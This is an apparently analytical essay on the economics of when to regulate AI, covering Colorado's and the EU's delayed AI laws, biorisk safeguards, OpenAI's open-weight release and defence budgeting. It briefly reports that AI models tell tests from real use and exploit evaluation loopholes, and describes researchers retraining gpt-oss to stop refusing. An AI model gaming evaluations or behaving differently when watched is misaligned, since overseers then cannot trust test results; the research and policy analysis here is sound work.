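Suppose a law would cost society 1 a year. The danger it addresses has a one-in-four chance of being real, and if it is, the law prevents damage of 4 a year. On average, the law breaks even. The legislature looks two years ahead. After the first year it will know whether the danger is real, and it can then repeal an unnecessary law or pass a necessary one. The table compares each choice with never having the law.

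| Assumption | Pass now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|
| Both the law and the damage can be stopped after a year | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Firms pay both years' costs at the start | 0 | 0.75 |
| Damage that starts in the first year can't be stopped | 0.75 | 0 |
| No news arrives | 0 | 0 |

Rinehart's argument applies when firms pay at the start, and the argument for early rules applies when the damage can't be stopped. Both arguments depend on new information arriving.

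Real legislatures don't always respond to new information. Let R be the chance that the legislature repeals an unnecessary law and P the chance that it passes a necessary one. If both the law and the damage can be stopped, passing the law now is worth 0.75R and waiting is worth 0.75P. The legislature should therefore pass the law now if it is more likely to repeal an unnecessary law than to pass a necessary one.

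*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) notes that Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. Such gridlock lowers both R and P, which makes mistakes harder to correct whichever choice Congress makes. Rinehart thinks the federal government should handle speculative risks instead of the states, but Congress may not be able to act when the evidence arrives. It might move faster in a crisis than the yearly total suggests, although laws written in a crisis may be poor.

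### The evidence dilemma

In the model, the news takes a year to arrive. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, doubt that evidence about AI will come so soon. They write that AI is quickly becoming more capable, but evidence of its risks is slow to emerge and hard to assess. They call this an "evidence dilemma" because policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. They recommend no particular policy.

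A legislature that waits for better test results before passing an AI law could get less reliable ones. Bengio and colleagues report that AI models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so testers may miss dangerous capabilities.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* suggests deferring work on some risks until more is known about the relevant capabilities, because safeguards will then be easier to design and some worries may prove unfounded. This assumes that capabilities don't usually jump when inputs such as computing power grow smoothly. But the inputs themselves can grow quickly, and the paper accepts that progress may accelerate. A developer can change its safeguards between models, but a legislature may need years to act, so a risk that a developer can safely defer may already be urgent for a legislature.

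One option is to agree on the response before the evidence arrives. The 2025 report describes early-warning systems that trigger specific safeguards when new evidence of risk appears, and schemes that require developers to show a model is safe before releasing it. A trigger shortens the time between evidence and action, but it works only if someone detects the danger.

### Break-even analysis and revisable rules

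In the Harvard Kennedy School working paper *Challenges in assessing the impacts of regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Gibson and Tang (2025) consider how officials should assess a proposed rule when its costs and benefits are very uncertain and the possible harm is close to existential. They discuss break-even analysis, real options and the precautionary principle.

Break-even analysis is a way to calculate how effective a rule must be to justify its cost. A rule that costs $1 billion a year and is meant to prevent a $10 trillion catastrophe breaks even if it lowers the yearly chance of that catastrophe by one in 10,000. The method worked for Germany's reactors because researchers had estimates of how often accidents happen, but nobody could observe a change of one in 10,000 in the risk from AI. When the possible harm is this large, almost any rule seems to pass the test, even if it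 has no effect.

Gibson and Tang conclude that policymakers should err on the side of caution, but also treat regulation as an investment with options to delay, expand, revise or abandon it. These recommendations are compatible if the first rules are easy to change. Following both also requires officials to monitor a rule's effects and reopen it when the evidence changes. Colorado and the European Union both reopened AI laws in 2026, but before the affected duties had applied to anyone.

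### Colorado repeals a law before it starts

In 2024, Colorado became the first US state to pass a comprehensive AI law. It was meant to prevent discrimination by "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations and asked legislators to revisit it before it took effect in February 2026. They failed to agree on changes in 2025 and, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026), only delayed it until June 2026.

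In April 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the law in federal court. The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side, and the court halted enforcement. Legislators then replaced the law by votes of 57–6 and 34–1, LawFuel reports, and Polis signed the replacement on May 14. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the new version drops the requirements for risk management and impact assessments. Companies must instead tell people when an automated system materially influences an important decision about them. If the decision goes against someone, the company must explain it within 30 days and, where commercially reasonable, offer human review.

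Colorado's legislators repealed their old AI law before it took effect, but this doesn't show that repeal is generally easy. The law had not yet protected anybody, so few people stood to lose anything they already had. Repeal also didn't recover what companies had spent. Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) warns businesses that any compliance programs they built around impact assessments were for a statute that will never take effect. A delayed start therefore doesn't prevent sunk costs, because careful companies begin spending before the law applies.

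The two years also didn't show whether impact assessments reduce discrimination, because no company ever had to carry one out under the law. Legislators learned that businesses objected to the cost and that the law might not survive in court. This was useful, but they could have learned most of it from a draft bill.

The same problem could recur with the new law, which is due to start on January 1, 2027. Colorado adopted the final rules only in late November. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) had asked for at least another twelve months after publication, or for duties that start in stages. He also complained that officials had published no figures for the cost of compliance. More time would make compliance cheaper, but Colorado would learn how the law works in practice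 only if the duties started in stages. According to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), xAI has 28 days from the rules' adoption to ask the court to block the law, and the attorney general can't enforce it until 14 days after the court rules on that request.

### What Europe expects to gain from the delay

The EU published its AI Act in July 2024. The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in recruitment, education, credit and law enforcement, were due to start in August 2026. An amendment that entered into force on July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027. For AI built into products such as medical devices and lifts, the duties now start on August 2, 2028. The EU kept much of the rest of the Act, including its ban on social scoring and its rules for general-purpose models.

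Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that the rules were officially postponed because the technical standards and the national enforcement authorities were late. Neither reason involves learning whether high-risk AI does harm. The delay may reduce the cost of complying, which is a legitimate gain, but it has quasi-option value only if somebody uses the time to learn something that could change the rules.

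The EU also chose fixed dates that don't depend on when the standards are finished. Fixed dates let companies plan, but the duties could start before the standards are ready, or later than they need to.

Postponement also has a lasting effect. High-risk systems already on the market when the duties start are exempt unless their makers significantly change the design, although systems for public authorities have a separate rule. For recruitment software, the delay gives companies another 16 months to launch products that may remain exempt for years. The EU could have limited this, and learned more, by starting on time in one area, such as recruitment, and tracking what compliance cost and which faults it revealed.

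Illinois is phasing in its requirements in roughly this way. A law signed in July 2026 requires certain large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, but doesn't require annual independent audits until 2028, according to National Law Review's *Colorado’s Revamped AI Law Charts a New Course*.

| Law | What is delayed | When it starts | What could be learned first |
|---|---|---|---|
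| EU AI Act | High-risk duties | December 2027 and August 2028 | Whether standards and authorities are ready |
| Colorado | Notices, explanations and human review | January 2027, with enforcement on hold | How the court views the law |
| Illinois | Independent audits | 2028 | What the frameworks and incident reports contain |

Illinois's delay is the most useful of the three because the early duties produce information relevant to the later audits. Legislators could still cancel or strengthen the audits after reading the reports, though they may not.

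### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, propose a third course called radical optionality. Governments would avoid heavy regulation for now but build up the information, staff and legal powers they would need to regulate well later. Winter and Bullock assume that AI may transform society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, possibly within ten years, and that nobody can predict how. They also assume that a technology with such military importance will eventually need some government oversight, and that governments will need years to build the capacity for it.

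Europe's delay supports the assumption about capacity. Two years after publishing the AI Act, the EU still lacked many of the standards and authorities it needed, even though it had known the deadline from the start.

The proposal resembles the pilot project in Tewari's model of a firm, where the pilot costs little and makes a later investment more profitable. In the two-year example, suppose a government has only a 40 percent chance of passing a necessary law and making it work. Waiting is then worth 0.3. If trained staff and better information raise the chance to 80 percent, waiting is worth 0.6, so the government should pay up to 0.3 for them. If the government has an even chance of repealing an unnecessary law, passing the law now is worth about 0.38, which is more than waiting without the added staff and information but less than waiting with them.

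Many of the measures would impose little burden. Winter and Bullock estimate that a reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. They also recommend protecting whistleblowers, paying for independent tests of models and making it easier for governments to hire experts. Britain's AI Security Institute has about ten times the funding of its American counterpart.

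They also want powers that regulators can adjust. A 2024 California bill, which the governor vetoed, covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base model behind one of the best systems available. An agency could have updated the definition of a covered model much faster than legislators could have passed another bill.

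Winter and Bullock apply the same reasoning to a 2025 proposal to bar US states from regulating AI for ten years, which the Senate rejected 99 to 1. They argue that Congress should not override state laws before deciding on a federal approach. Because Congress passes so few laws, a ban on state rules would probably last, and the country would have neither state nor federal regulation.

They go too far in proposing "almost unlimited" spending on preparation. They argue that a 5 percent chance of improving such an important transition would justify the cost, but this doesn't show that each extra dollar improves it. They also say that more money won't be enough unless governments change how they hire. Capacity can also disappear. The Biden-era reporting rule was never completed because President Trump revoked the order it depended on.

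Critics may worry more about governments using the new powers too soon. Bullock (2026) compares this to giving an agency a hammer and trusting it not to imagine nails. He can't rule out abuse, but he expects companies to benefit too, because a capable agency could respond to a public outcry with targeted rules. Winter and Bullock leave broader emergency powers out of their proposal because governments might use them against political opponents. This is sensible because test results and trained staff are much harder to misuse than a power to seize or shut down a company.

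### Whether early laws prevent learning

Adam Thierer, a libertarian writer, favors "permissionless innovation", in which governments enforce existing laws and encourage voluntary standards but otherwise leave developers free. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2019) lists ten ways it thinks precautionary policies harm AI, including slower and more expensive development, lower quality and less adoption. Many of these describe the same loss in different ways, and a list can't show how large the loss is or whether the harm avoided is larger.

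The stronger criticism is that regulation stops people learning from use. An essay published by AEI gives the example of laws that required a man with a flag to accompany early road locomotives. When the laws were repealed, other road users did not know how fast the vehicles could go and didn't get out of the way in time. The essay concludes that the laws caused more injuries by discouraging people from learning. This may be true, but a rise in injuries alone would not prove it, because faster traffic would have caused more accidents after repeal anyway.

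As in Gans's model of adoption, this objection is strongest when people can learn about a system only by using it and can withdraw it if it proves harmful. It supports small trials more than it supports having no rules. The Cato Institute, also libertarian, recommends regulatory sandboxes and pilot programs so that officials can find gaps in the law as they appear. New Zealand's Ministry for Regulation, in *Artificial intelligence*, also favors sandboxes and staged deployment, partly because AI's harms may be irreversible.

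In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply to the critics that demanding too much evidence before regulating leads governments to neglect some risks systematically, and that the first AI rules should help people identify and study those risks. They recall that defenders of tobacco in the 1960s and of fossil fuels in the 1980s called for more evidence to delay regulation. These precedents don't show that today's critics are insincere, and the evidence against tobacco in 1965 was much stronger than today's evidence for most of AI's suspected dangers. But the argument doesn't depend on anyone's motives, because a duty to report incidents or publish test results gives everyone more evidence while leaving people free to use AI.

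Existing law already covers much discrimination in hiring, so Rinehart's case for waiting is reasonable there. But Winter and Bullock note that a developer could probably have legally released, without warning, a model as good at finding software vulnerabilities as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Rinehart himself writes that detection matters more than prevention for existential risks. If so, governments have good reason to require reports now, although detection helps only if there is still time to respond.

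## Safeguards against biological misuse and the release of model weights

The way a developer releases a model affects whether there is still time to respond to a new danger. If people can use the model only through the developer's servers, the developer can still add or relax safeguards, or withdraw the model. It can do none of this once it has published the model's weights, the trained parameters that let anyone run and modify the model. In 2025, developers released models in both ways before anyone knew how much AI could help a novice make a biological weapon.

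### Safeguards without proof

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its AI Safety Level 3 protections. Company policy requires these for any model that could significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that the model clearly outperformed its predecessor on some relevant tests, so the company could not rule out that it needed the protections. The Stack reports that Anthropic's testers found "substantially increased risk" in parts of the process of acquiring a biological weapon, but also critical errors that would have stopped many people from succeeding.

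The protections include AI systems called classifiers, which monitor requests and answers and block a narrow range of information about biological weapons. They also include more than 100 security controls against theft of the weights. A thief could run the model without the classifiers, so Anthropic could no longer correct the release after a theft.

OpenAI took a similar precaution in July for ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. It treated the model as having "High" biological capability, which its rules define as being able to meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. OpenAI admits in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it had no "definitive evidence" of this, but explains that its earlier models were already close to the threshold and that several small improvements could together take a model past it. Outside experts thought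 the agent could greatly help people who have laboratory experience, although its mistakes might set them back by months. According to Fortune (2025), the safeguards include refusing suspicious requests and flagging others for expert review. OpenAI then took the same precaution with GPT-5, again without definitive evidence.

Either company could later relax its safeguards. Anthropic said it might remove or adjust its own if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold. Gollier and Treich think precautions should be provisional in this way.

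In the meantime, classifiers sometimes block legitimate work, such as vaccine research. Anthropic calls such errors "inevitable" and offers exemptions to organizations it has vetted. Suppose the safeguards cost $5 million a month in blocked work and extra computing, and that without them a dangerous model would cause an average of $500 million in damage a month. If the safeguards prevent half of that damage, they are worthwhile when the model has more than a 2 percent chance of being dangerous.

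This is almost an ordinary cost-benefit calculation, because the company can reverse either choice next month. The cost of developing the classifiers is sunk, but the company can use what it learns on later models, as with the pilot in Tewari's model. Anthropic gave this as one of its reasons, saying it wanted to start refining the protections before it needed them.

### OpenAI's open-weight model

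OpenAI planned to publish the weights of a new model in mid-July 2025, but a few days beforehand Altman postponed the release to allow more safety tests. He wrote that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back", according to BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again*. The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) reports that he gave no new date. OpenAI published the model, gpt-oss-120b, and a smaller version on August 5, about three weeks late.

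Developers usually test whether a model refuses dangerous requests. These tests are of little use for open weights, because an attacker can retrain the model to stop refusing. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that the company could not then add safeguards or revoke access.

OpenAI's researchers therefore retrained gpt-oss-120b as an attacker might, so that it would comply with every request and be as capable as possible in biology and hacking (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of a million dollars or more. They compared the retrained model with three open-weight models from Chinese companies and with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below High.

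On OpenAI's own four biology tests, the retrained model beat o3 by one point on one and did worse on the other three. It roughly matched or slightly beat the best open model on three of the tests and clearly beat it on the fourth. It also scored below o3 at hacking. Wallace and colleagues concluded that publishing the weights would add only a small risk, and this contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish them.

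The researchers warn that their results are noisy. A real attacker might have better data or tools, so the tests could understate the danger. But the researchers didn't retrain the rival open models, which probably exaggerates gpt-oss's lead over them.

Delaying a release for tests has quasi-option value only if some result would have stopped the release. Outsiders can't tell whether any result would have stopped OpenAI's. METR (2025), an organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed OpenAI's method and made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI said it had adopted nine. It did not fully adopt the recommendation to publish clear criteria for High capability. OpenAI told METR that it had set thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not reveal them. METR also worked under a nondisclosure agreement and did not assess whether OpenAI should publish the weights.

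### A trial with 153 novices

While OpenAI was preparing this release, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues in Massachusetts were testing whether AI helps novices in a real laboratory (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to one of two groups. One could use the internet without AI, and the other also had the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4 and o3, with the safety classifiers turned off. For eight weeks, the participants worked without guidance on five tasks that together model how scientists produce a virus.

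Three of the tasks formed the core sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI completed it (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). The difference is far too small to show that AI made people worse at the sequence.

The trial could also easily have missed a real benefit, because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

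They then pooled the results from all five tasks, an analysis they had not planned before the trial. It suggests that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could somewhat reduce the chance of success or more than double it. People with AI also got further on almost every task, though both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

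The trial is some evidence that Opus 4 didn't need its safeguards, since the participants used that model without the classifiers. The evidence isn't conclusive, because an effect near the top of the interval might well count as significant help. It also doesn't show that Anthropic made a mistake, because nobody had these results in May 2025, and even a small chance of great damage could justify safeguards that the company could later remove.

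The trial's results came too late to help with that decision anyway. Hong and colleagues published them in February 2026, nine months after Anthropic released Opus 4. By then, Anthropic had replaced Opus 4 with a more capable model, Claude Opus 4.6. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many tests into an index of general capability. Opus 4 scores 143 on this index, and Opus 4.6 scores 155.

The trial is more useful for judging OpenAI's open-weight release, because people can keep using a published model indefinitely. Even the retrained gpt-oss was no better than o3 overall, and o3 was one of the models that gave novices little measurable help. This is reassuring, but people may build better tools around the published weights, and the trial did not cover skilled attackers.

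### What the newer models add

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, reports further improvements in scientific reasoning. Anthropic also now assesses whether a model could help well-resourced expert teams create novel weapons, which is much harder than helping a novice make a known one. According to *CB Threat Models*, an online summary of this assessment for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic decided that the model had not reached this level. Among other weaknesses, it could not tell workable approaches from unworkable ones well enough to replace an expert.

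A model can fall short of that standard and still help novices a great deal, so neither the assessment nor higher scores resolve the question Hong and colleagues studied. When Anthropic introduced its safeguards, Ho and Berg (2025) asked whether developers' tests measure the real danger, in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. Hong and colleagues suggest that such tests may overstate how much AI helps novices, who often can't recognize a wrong answer or don't know what to ask next.

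Hong and colleagues' trial may understate what novices could do with AI now, because models have improved and people have had more practice with them. But the trial left out some of the hardest parts of a real attempt, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and the participants did each task separately. The researchers say their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

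The risk from current models is probably higher than the trial suggests, but nobody can infer how much higher from a system card. A larger trial with 2026 models would provide better evidence. If it took as long as the first one, with eight weeks in the laboratory and six months until publication, developers would have to decide about their next models before seeing the results.

### When to publish the weights

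Under the rule for real options, a developer should publish a model's weights now only if the net present value of publishing exceeds the quasi-option value plus the simple option value (NPV > QOV + SOV). The alternative is to keep offering the model as a closed service with safeguards, so only benefits that the closed service can't provide should count toward the NPV.

Open weights let people adapt a model and run it on their own computers without a classifier wrongly blocking their work. They also increase competition. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the latest open models can do many of the coding tasks that have earned Anthropic most of its revenue. These benefits are hard to value in money, and releasing a new model's weights adds to them only if the model improves on existing open models.

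Suppose publishing a model would bring extra benefits worth 1 a month. There is a 10 percent chance that the model is dangerous, in which case publishing it would also do damage worth 8 a month. The expected net gain from publishing is therefore 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 a month. Both effects last until somebody else publishes a comparable model, because people would have had one from then on anyway. A three-month test would show whether the model is dangerous.

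If others will publish in six months, publishing now is worth 6 × 0.2, or 1.2. Waiting three months without a test and then publishing is worth 3 × 0.2, or 0.6, which is the simple option value. If the developer waits for the test, it has a 90 percent chance of being able to publish a safe model three months before others publish, which is worth 0.9 × 3, or 2.7. The quasi-option value is 2.7 − 0.6, or 2.1. The table gives the results for other delays.

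| Months until others publish a comparable model | NPV | SOV | QOV | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | Publish now |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.7 | Wait, just |
| 6 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 2.1 | Wait |
| 12 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 6.3 | Wait |

The value of waiting falls quickly as rivals get closer to publishing, because the test uses up most of the time in which its result could matter. In this example, waiting is better only if others need more than about 3.9 months to publish. That threshold rises to about 4.7 months if the test would catch a dangerous model only half the time. With a perfect test that takes only three weeks, as long as OpenAI's delay, the developer should wait unless others will publish within about four weeks.

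But a close rival does not justify publishing a model that is expected to do more harm than good. If the damage were 12 a month instead of 8, publishing untested would lose 0.2 a month on average, and the developer should not do it even if others were only weeks behind. Better closed services could also make publishing a net loss. With damage at 8 a month, publishing would lose 0.1 a month on average if exemptions for vetted researchers met enough demand to reduce the extra benefits of open weights from 1 to 0.7.

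### How far behind open models are

Epoch AI estimates that from January to May 2026, the best open-weight models were an average of four months behind the best closed ones. It counts an open model as having caught up unless the closed model is significantly better. If the open model has to score higher than the closed one, the gap is six months. Epoch AI thinks the true gap may be larger, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and companies don't always release their best closed models.

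In the example, four months is close to the point where a three-month test stops being worthwhile, while six months leaves plenty of time for one. However, the index measures general capability, and the gap in biology may differ.

The average gap also doesn't quite measure how long others will take to match a particular model, which is what its developer needs to know. Others seem to have matched gpt-oss-120b before it was released. It scores 141 on Epoch AI's index, while an open model that the Chinese company Alibaba had released 11 days earlier scores 146, although the margins of error overlap. Publishing gpt-oss therefore probably added little danger and little benefit, except perhaps in biology, where the retrained version had a small lead. With so little at stake, a three-week delay was a precaution with little downside.

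Safeguards on closed models lose some of their value in the same way. OpenAI released GPT-5 with its biological safeguards in August 2025. By April 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot had published the weights of Kimi K2.6, which scores slightly higher than GPT-5 on the index. If the two models are also similar in biology, anyone GPT-5 refuses can use Kimi instead, and OpenAI's safeguards delayed their access by about eight months. The delay is valuable if governments and laboratories use it to prepare defenses.

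If each developer can justify releasing a model by assuming a rival soon will, none of them counts the harm they do together. Suppose each new open model makes an attack 10 percent more likely than it was before. Each increase seems minor, but seven releases would almost double the likelihood of an attack.

Wallace and colleagues recognize this problem and advise developers to consider an open model's absolute risk as well as the risk it adds. OpenAI had reasoned the same way when it applied safeguards to ChatGPT agent because small improvements add up. It based its decision to publish gpt-oss on both the small size of the step and its judgment that the retrained model was below the High threshold. If a future open model is above that threshold, the existence of other open models that are nearly as capable will be a much weaker defense for publishing it.

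## Dividing a defence budget between AI-enabled threats

In addition to the safeguards developers build against misuse, governments can pay for vaccines, more secure software and staff who watch for attacks. They have to divide the money between threat domains, which are classes of attack that AI can assist, such as biological, cyber and persuasion attacks. If nobody expects to learn more about these threats, the task is simply to get the most from each dollar. The prospect of learning more changes which kinds of defence to buy and when to buy them.

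### Where the last dollar does the most good

Suppose a government expects biological attacks to cause an average of $160 million of damage a year, cyberattacks $80 million and persuasion attacks $40 million. Every $10 million of yearly spending on a threat halves the remaining expected damage from it. The government has $60 million a year to spend.

| Domain | Expected damage without defence | Best spending | Expected damage that remains |
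|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 160 | 30 | 20 |
| Cyber | 80 | 20 | 20 |
| Persuasion | 40 | 10 | 20 |

This leaves total expected damage of $60 million, compared with $70 million if the government splits the money equally and $122.5 million if it spends everything on biology. The rule is to move money between domains until the last dollar prevents the same expected damage in each. Here another $1 million would prevent about $1.3 million of expected damage in any of the three, so the budget is slightly too small. A government free to set the total would spend about $74 million.

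The remaining damage is equal across domains only because the defences are equally effective. If it took $20 million to halve the biological damage, the government should spend $35 million on biology, $17.5 million on cyber defence and $7.5 million on persuasion. The remaining biological damage would still be twice that in either of the other domains, because halving it would cost twice as much.

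A permanent loss already counts for more under this rule, since a loss of 10 a year forever is counted as 250. If officials then doubled the biological figure because those losses are irreversible, they would count permanence twice. In the example, they would move almost $7 million from the other domains to biology, and total expected damage would rise from $60 million to $63 million.

A large expected loss isn't enough to justify spending, because the money also has to work. Gordon and Loeb (2002) showed this for a firm protecting a set of information. Let L be the loss from a successful attack multiplied by the chance that somebody attacks, and v the vulnerability, which is the chance that an attack succeeds. The expected loss is vL. In one version of their model, spending z lowers the vulnerability from v to v^(αz+1), where α measures how effective the spending is. This is the same as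 v × e^(−kz), with k = α ln(1/v). The firm minimizes the remaining expected loss plus the spending, which gives

z = ln(kvL)/k,

or zero if kvL is below 1.

Suppose L is $20 million and α is 1, with z measured in millions of dollars. The firm should spend $2.8 million if the vulnerability is 50 percent and $6.1 million if it is 90 percent. At 95 percent it should spend nothing, because k is so small that a dollar of defence prevents less than a dollar of loss. Likewise, if nobody knows how to reduce society's exposure in the domain where it is greatest, a government may be right to spend little there.

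The formula also limits total spending to 1/e, or about 37 percent, of the expected loss, because spending as a share of that loss is ln(m)/m, where m is kvL, and this is never more than 1/e. *Investing in Cybersecurity* gives the same limit for two broad classes of defence, but it doesn't hold for every defence. If the only defence for sale is one that removes a threat completely, it can be worth paying almost the whole expected loss for it.

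### Why catastrophes can't be ranked one at a time

The rule so far treats a dollar as equally valuable however much society spends or loses. This is reasonable for most cyberattacks, but a severe pandemic could make a whole country much poorer. Martin and Pindyck (2015) showed in *Averting Catastrophes* that projects to prevent such large losses depend on one another, so officials can't approve each one separately.

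In their simplest example, society consumes 1 today and would consume 1 later, but two catastrophes will each halve later consumption unless averted. Averting either one costs 35 percent of consumption in both periods. The benefit of consuming c is −1/c, which corresponds to a relative risk aversion of 2.

| Catastrophes averted | Consumption today | Consumption later | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
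| Neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5 |
| One | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Both | 0.42 | 0.42 | −4.73 |

Society would give up as much as 40 percent of its consumption to avert either catastrophe while the other still threatened. Each project therefore passes a cost-benefit test, but society should carry out only one. After paying for the first, it has less to spend, so each further sacrifice hurts more. It also has less reason to fear being poor later, because it has already averted one of the catastrophes.

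For any number of catastrophes, let w be the largest share of consumption society would give up to avert one of them, τ the share it would actually have to give up, and γ relative risk aversion. Martin and Pindyck convert these shares into

B = (1 − w)^(1−γ) − 1 and K = (1 − τ)^(1−γ) − 1.

Society should choose the set of projects with the highest value of

(1 + the sum of the Bs) ÷ (the product of the (1 + K)s).

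Choosing the best single project first and then adding others can miss the best combination. Suppose one catastrophe has a B of 1 and a K of 0.5, and two others each have a B of 0.6 and a K of 0.25. If society could avert only one, it should choose the first, which scores 2/1.5, or 1.33. Averting all three scores 1.37, but averting only the other two scores 1.41, the best result.

Martin and Pindyck apply the formula to rough figures for seven catastrophes. They put the chance of major bioterrorism at 4 percent a year, its average damage at about 3 percent of consumption and the cost of preventing it at 3 percent. Society should prevent it if γ is 2 but not if γ is 4, even though in the second case it would be willing to give up 7.9 percent of consumption to do so. The reason is a natural "mega-virus", which is half as likely but far more damaging. Once society has averted one catastrophe,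 another is worth averting only if its B divided by its K is more than 1 plus the first one's B. With a γ of 4, that threshold is 3.03 after averting the mega-virus, and the ratio for bioterrorism is only 2.9.

Martin and Pindyck call the figures for bioterrorism speculative. The table also counts the cost of preventing each of the two biological threats separately, although the same vaccine factories and disease monitoring could help against both. Their framework allows the two to be treated as one catastrophe with a single cost. Officials should take the same approach to AI. Security that stops thieves from stealing a model's weights reduces both biological and cyber misuse, so officials should add up its benefits in both domains when weighing its cost.

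Most defence projects are too small to need this correction. If society would give up only 0.1 percent of its consumption for each of two projects, averting one threat raises the hurdle for the other by about a tenth of a percent when γ is 2. But the size of a project's benefit matters as well as its cost, so a cheap project that prevented a devastating pandemic would noticeably reduce the value of the others.

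### How large the budget should be

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the value US agencies place on a life, about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in response to a death rate of about 0.3 percent.

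His model has a single risk of extinction, which arrives after about ten years. In the main case, the risk is 1 percent and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. The calculation counts only the lives of people alive today.

Since nobody knows these values, Jones drew them at random 10 million times. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. In 65 percent of the draws it was at least 1 percent, or about $290 billion a year in the United States, and in 33 percent it was zero. Zero is best when the risk is small and spending does little to reduce it. With the other values kept as in the main case, zero is best if the risk over the decade is below about 0.24 percent.

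The average of the best amounts across the draws need not be the best amount for a real government to spend. In each draw, the government knows how dangerous AI is and how well its money works when it picks an amount, but a real government has to pick one before it knows either. Jones told Stanford's business school that he can't say exactly what the right number is (Gilson, 2026).

The risk he considers also combines two dangers, a weapon such as an engineered virus in the wrong hands and an AI that escapes human control. A budget for threat domains covers only the first. He estimates a total but doesn't say how to divide it.

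The models of Jones and of Martin and Pindyck don't include learning, so they don't estimate the quasi-option value of defences in different domains. The next two examples use invented numbers to show how learning would change the division of the budget.

### Buying now or waiting for news

Suppose a threat has an even chance of being real. If it is real, it has a 2 percent chance each year of causing a permanent loss of 250. The expected loss is 5 a year if the threat is real, and 2.5 a year on average. The government looks two years ahead, with a discount factor of 0.96. It can buy a defence that, while it lasts, removes the threat, at a sunk cost of C.

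If the choice is now or never, the defence is worth

2.5 + 0.96 × 0.98 × 2.5 = 4.85,

where the 0.98 allows for the chance that the loss has already happened. The government should buy at any price below that.

Now suppose it will know after a year whether the threat is real. If it waits, it will buy only if the threat is real and the loss hasn't happened yet, which has a 49 percent chance. The defence will then prevent an expected loss of 5. Waiting is therefore worth

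0.96 × 0.49 × (5 − C).

Buying now is worth 4.85 − C, which is more than waiting is worth only if C is below 4.72. At a price of 4.80, buying now is worth 0.05 and waiting is worth 0.09. Option value here favours delaying the defence, even though the loss it protects against is permanent, because the money spent on it cannot be recovered.

The gap between 4.72 and 4.85 is small only because the example ends after two years, so a defence bought next year protects people for just one. If the threat and the defence both last indefinitely, the defence is worth 42.2 to a government that must buy it now or never, but a government that can wait should still buy it now only if the price is below 4.72. Waiting a year adds 2.5 in expected losses, as before, but saves 53 percent of the price on average, because the government may never need to pay. At a price of 20, waiting is worth 30.3, compared with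 22.2 for buying now.

How long the government should wait depends on when the news will come.

| Years until the news | Buy now if the price is below |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7 |
| 5 | 17.6 |
| 10 | 26.5 |
| No news ever | 42.2 |

A government that can buy the defence for 20 should wait for an answer due in five years, but not for one due in ten.

The time it takes to build a defence is a reason to hurry when the danger is growing, but not when it is the same every year. With a constant danger, a one-year building time postpones protection by a year whenever the government places the order, and it lowers the price at which the government should order now from 4.72 to 4.44. With a growing danger, delay can leave a gap in protection. If a dangerous model will arrive in three years and a vaccine plant takes two years to build, the government can wait one year for news without losing any protection.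 Each further month of waiting would add a month without the vaccine after the model arrives. Paying for the plant's design now would shorten the building time and so let the government safely wait longer.

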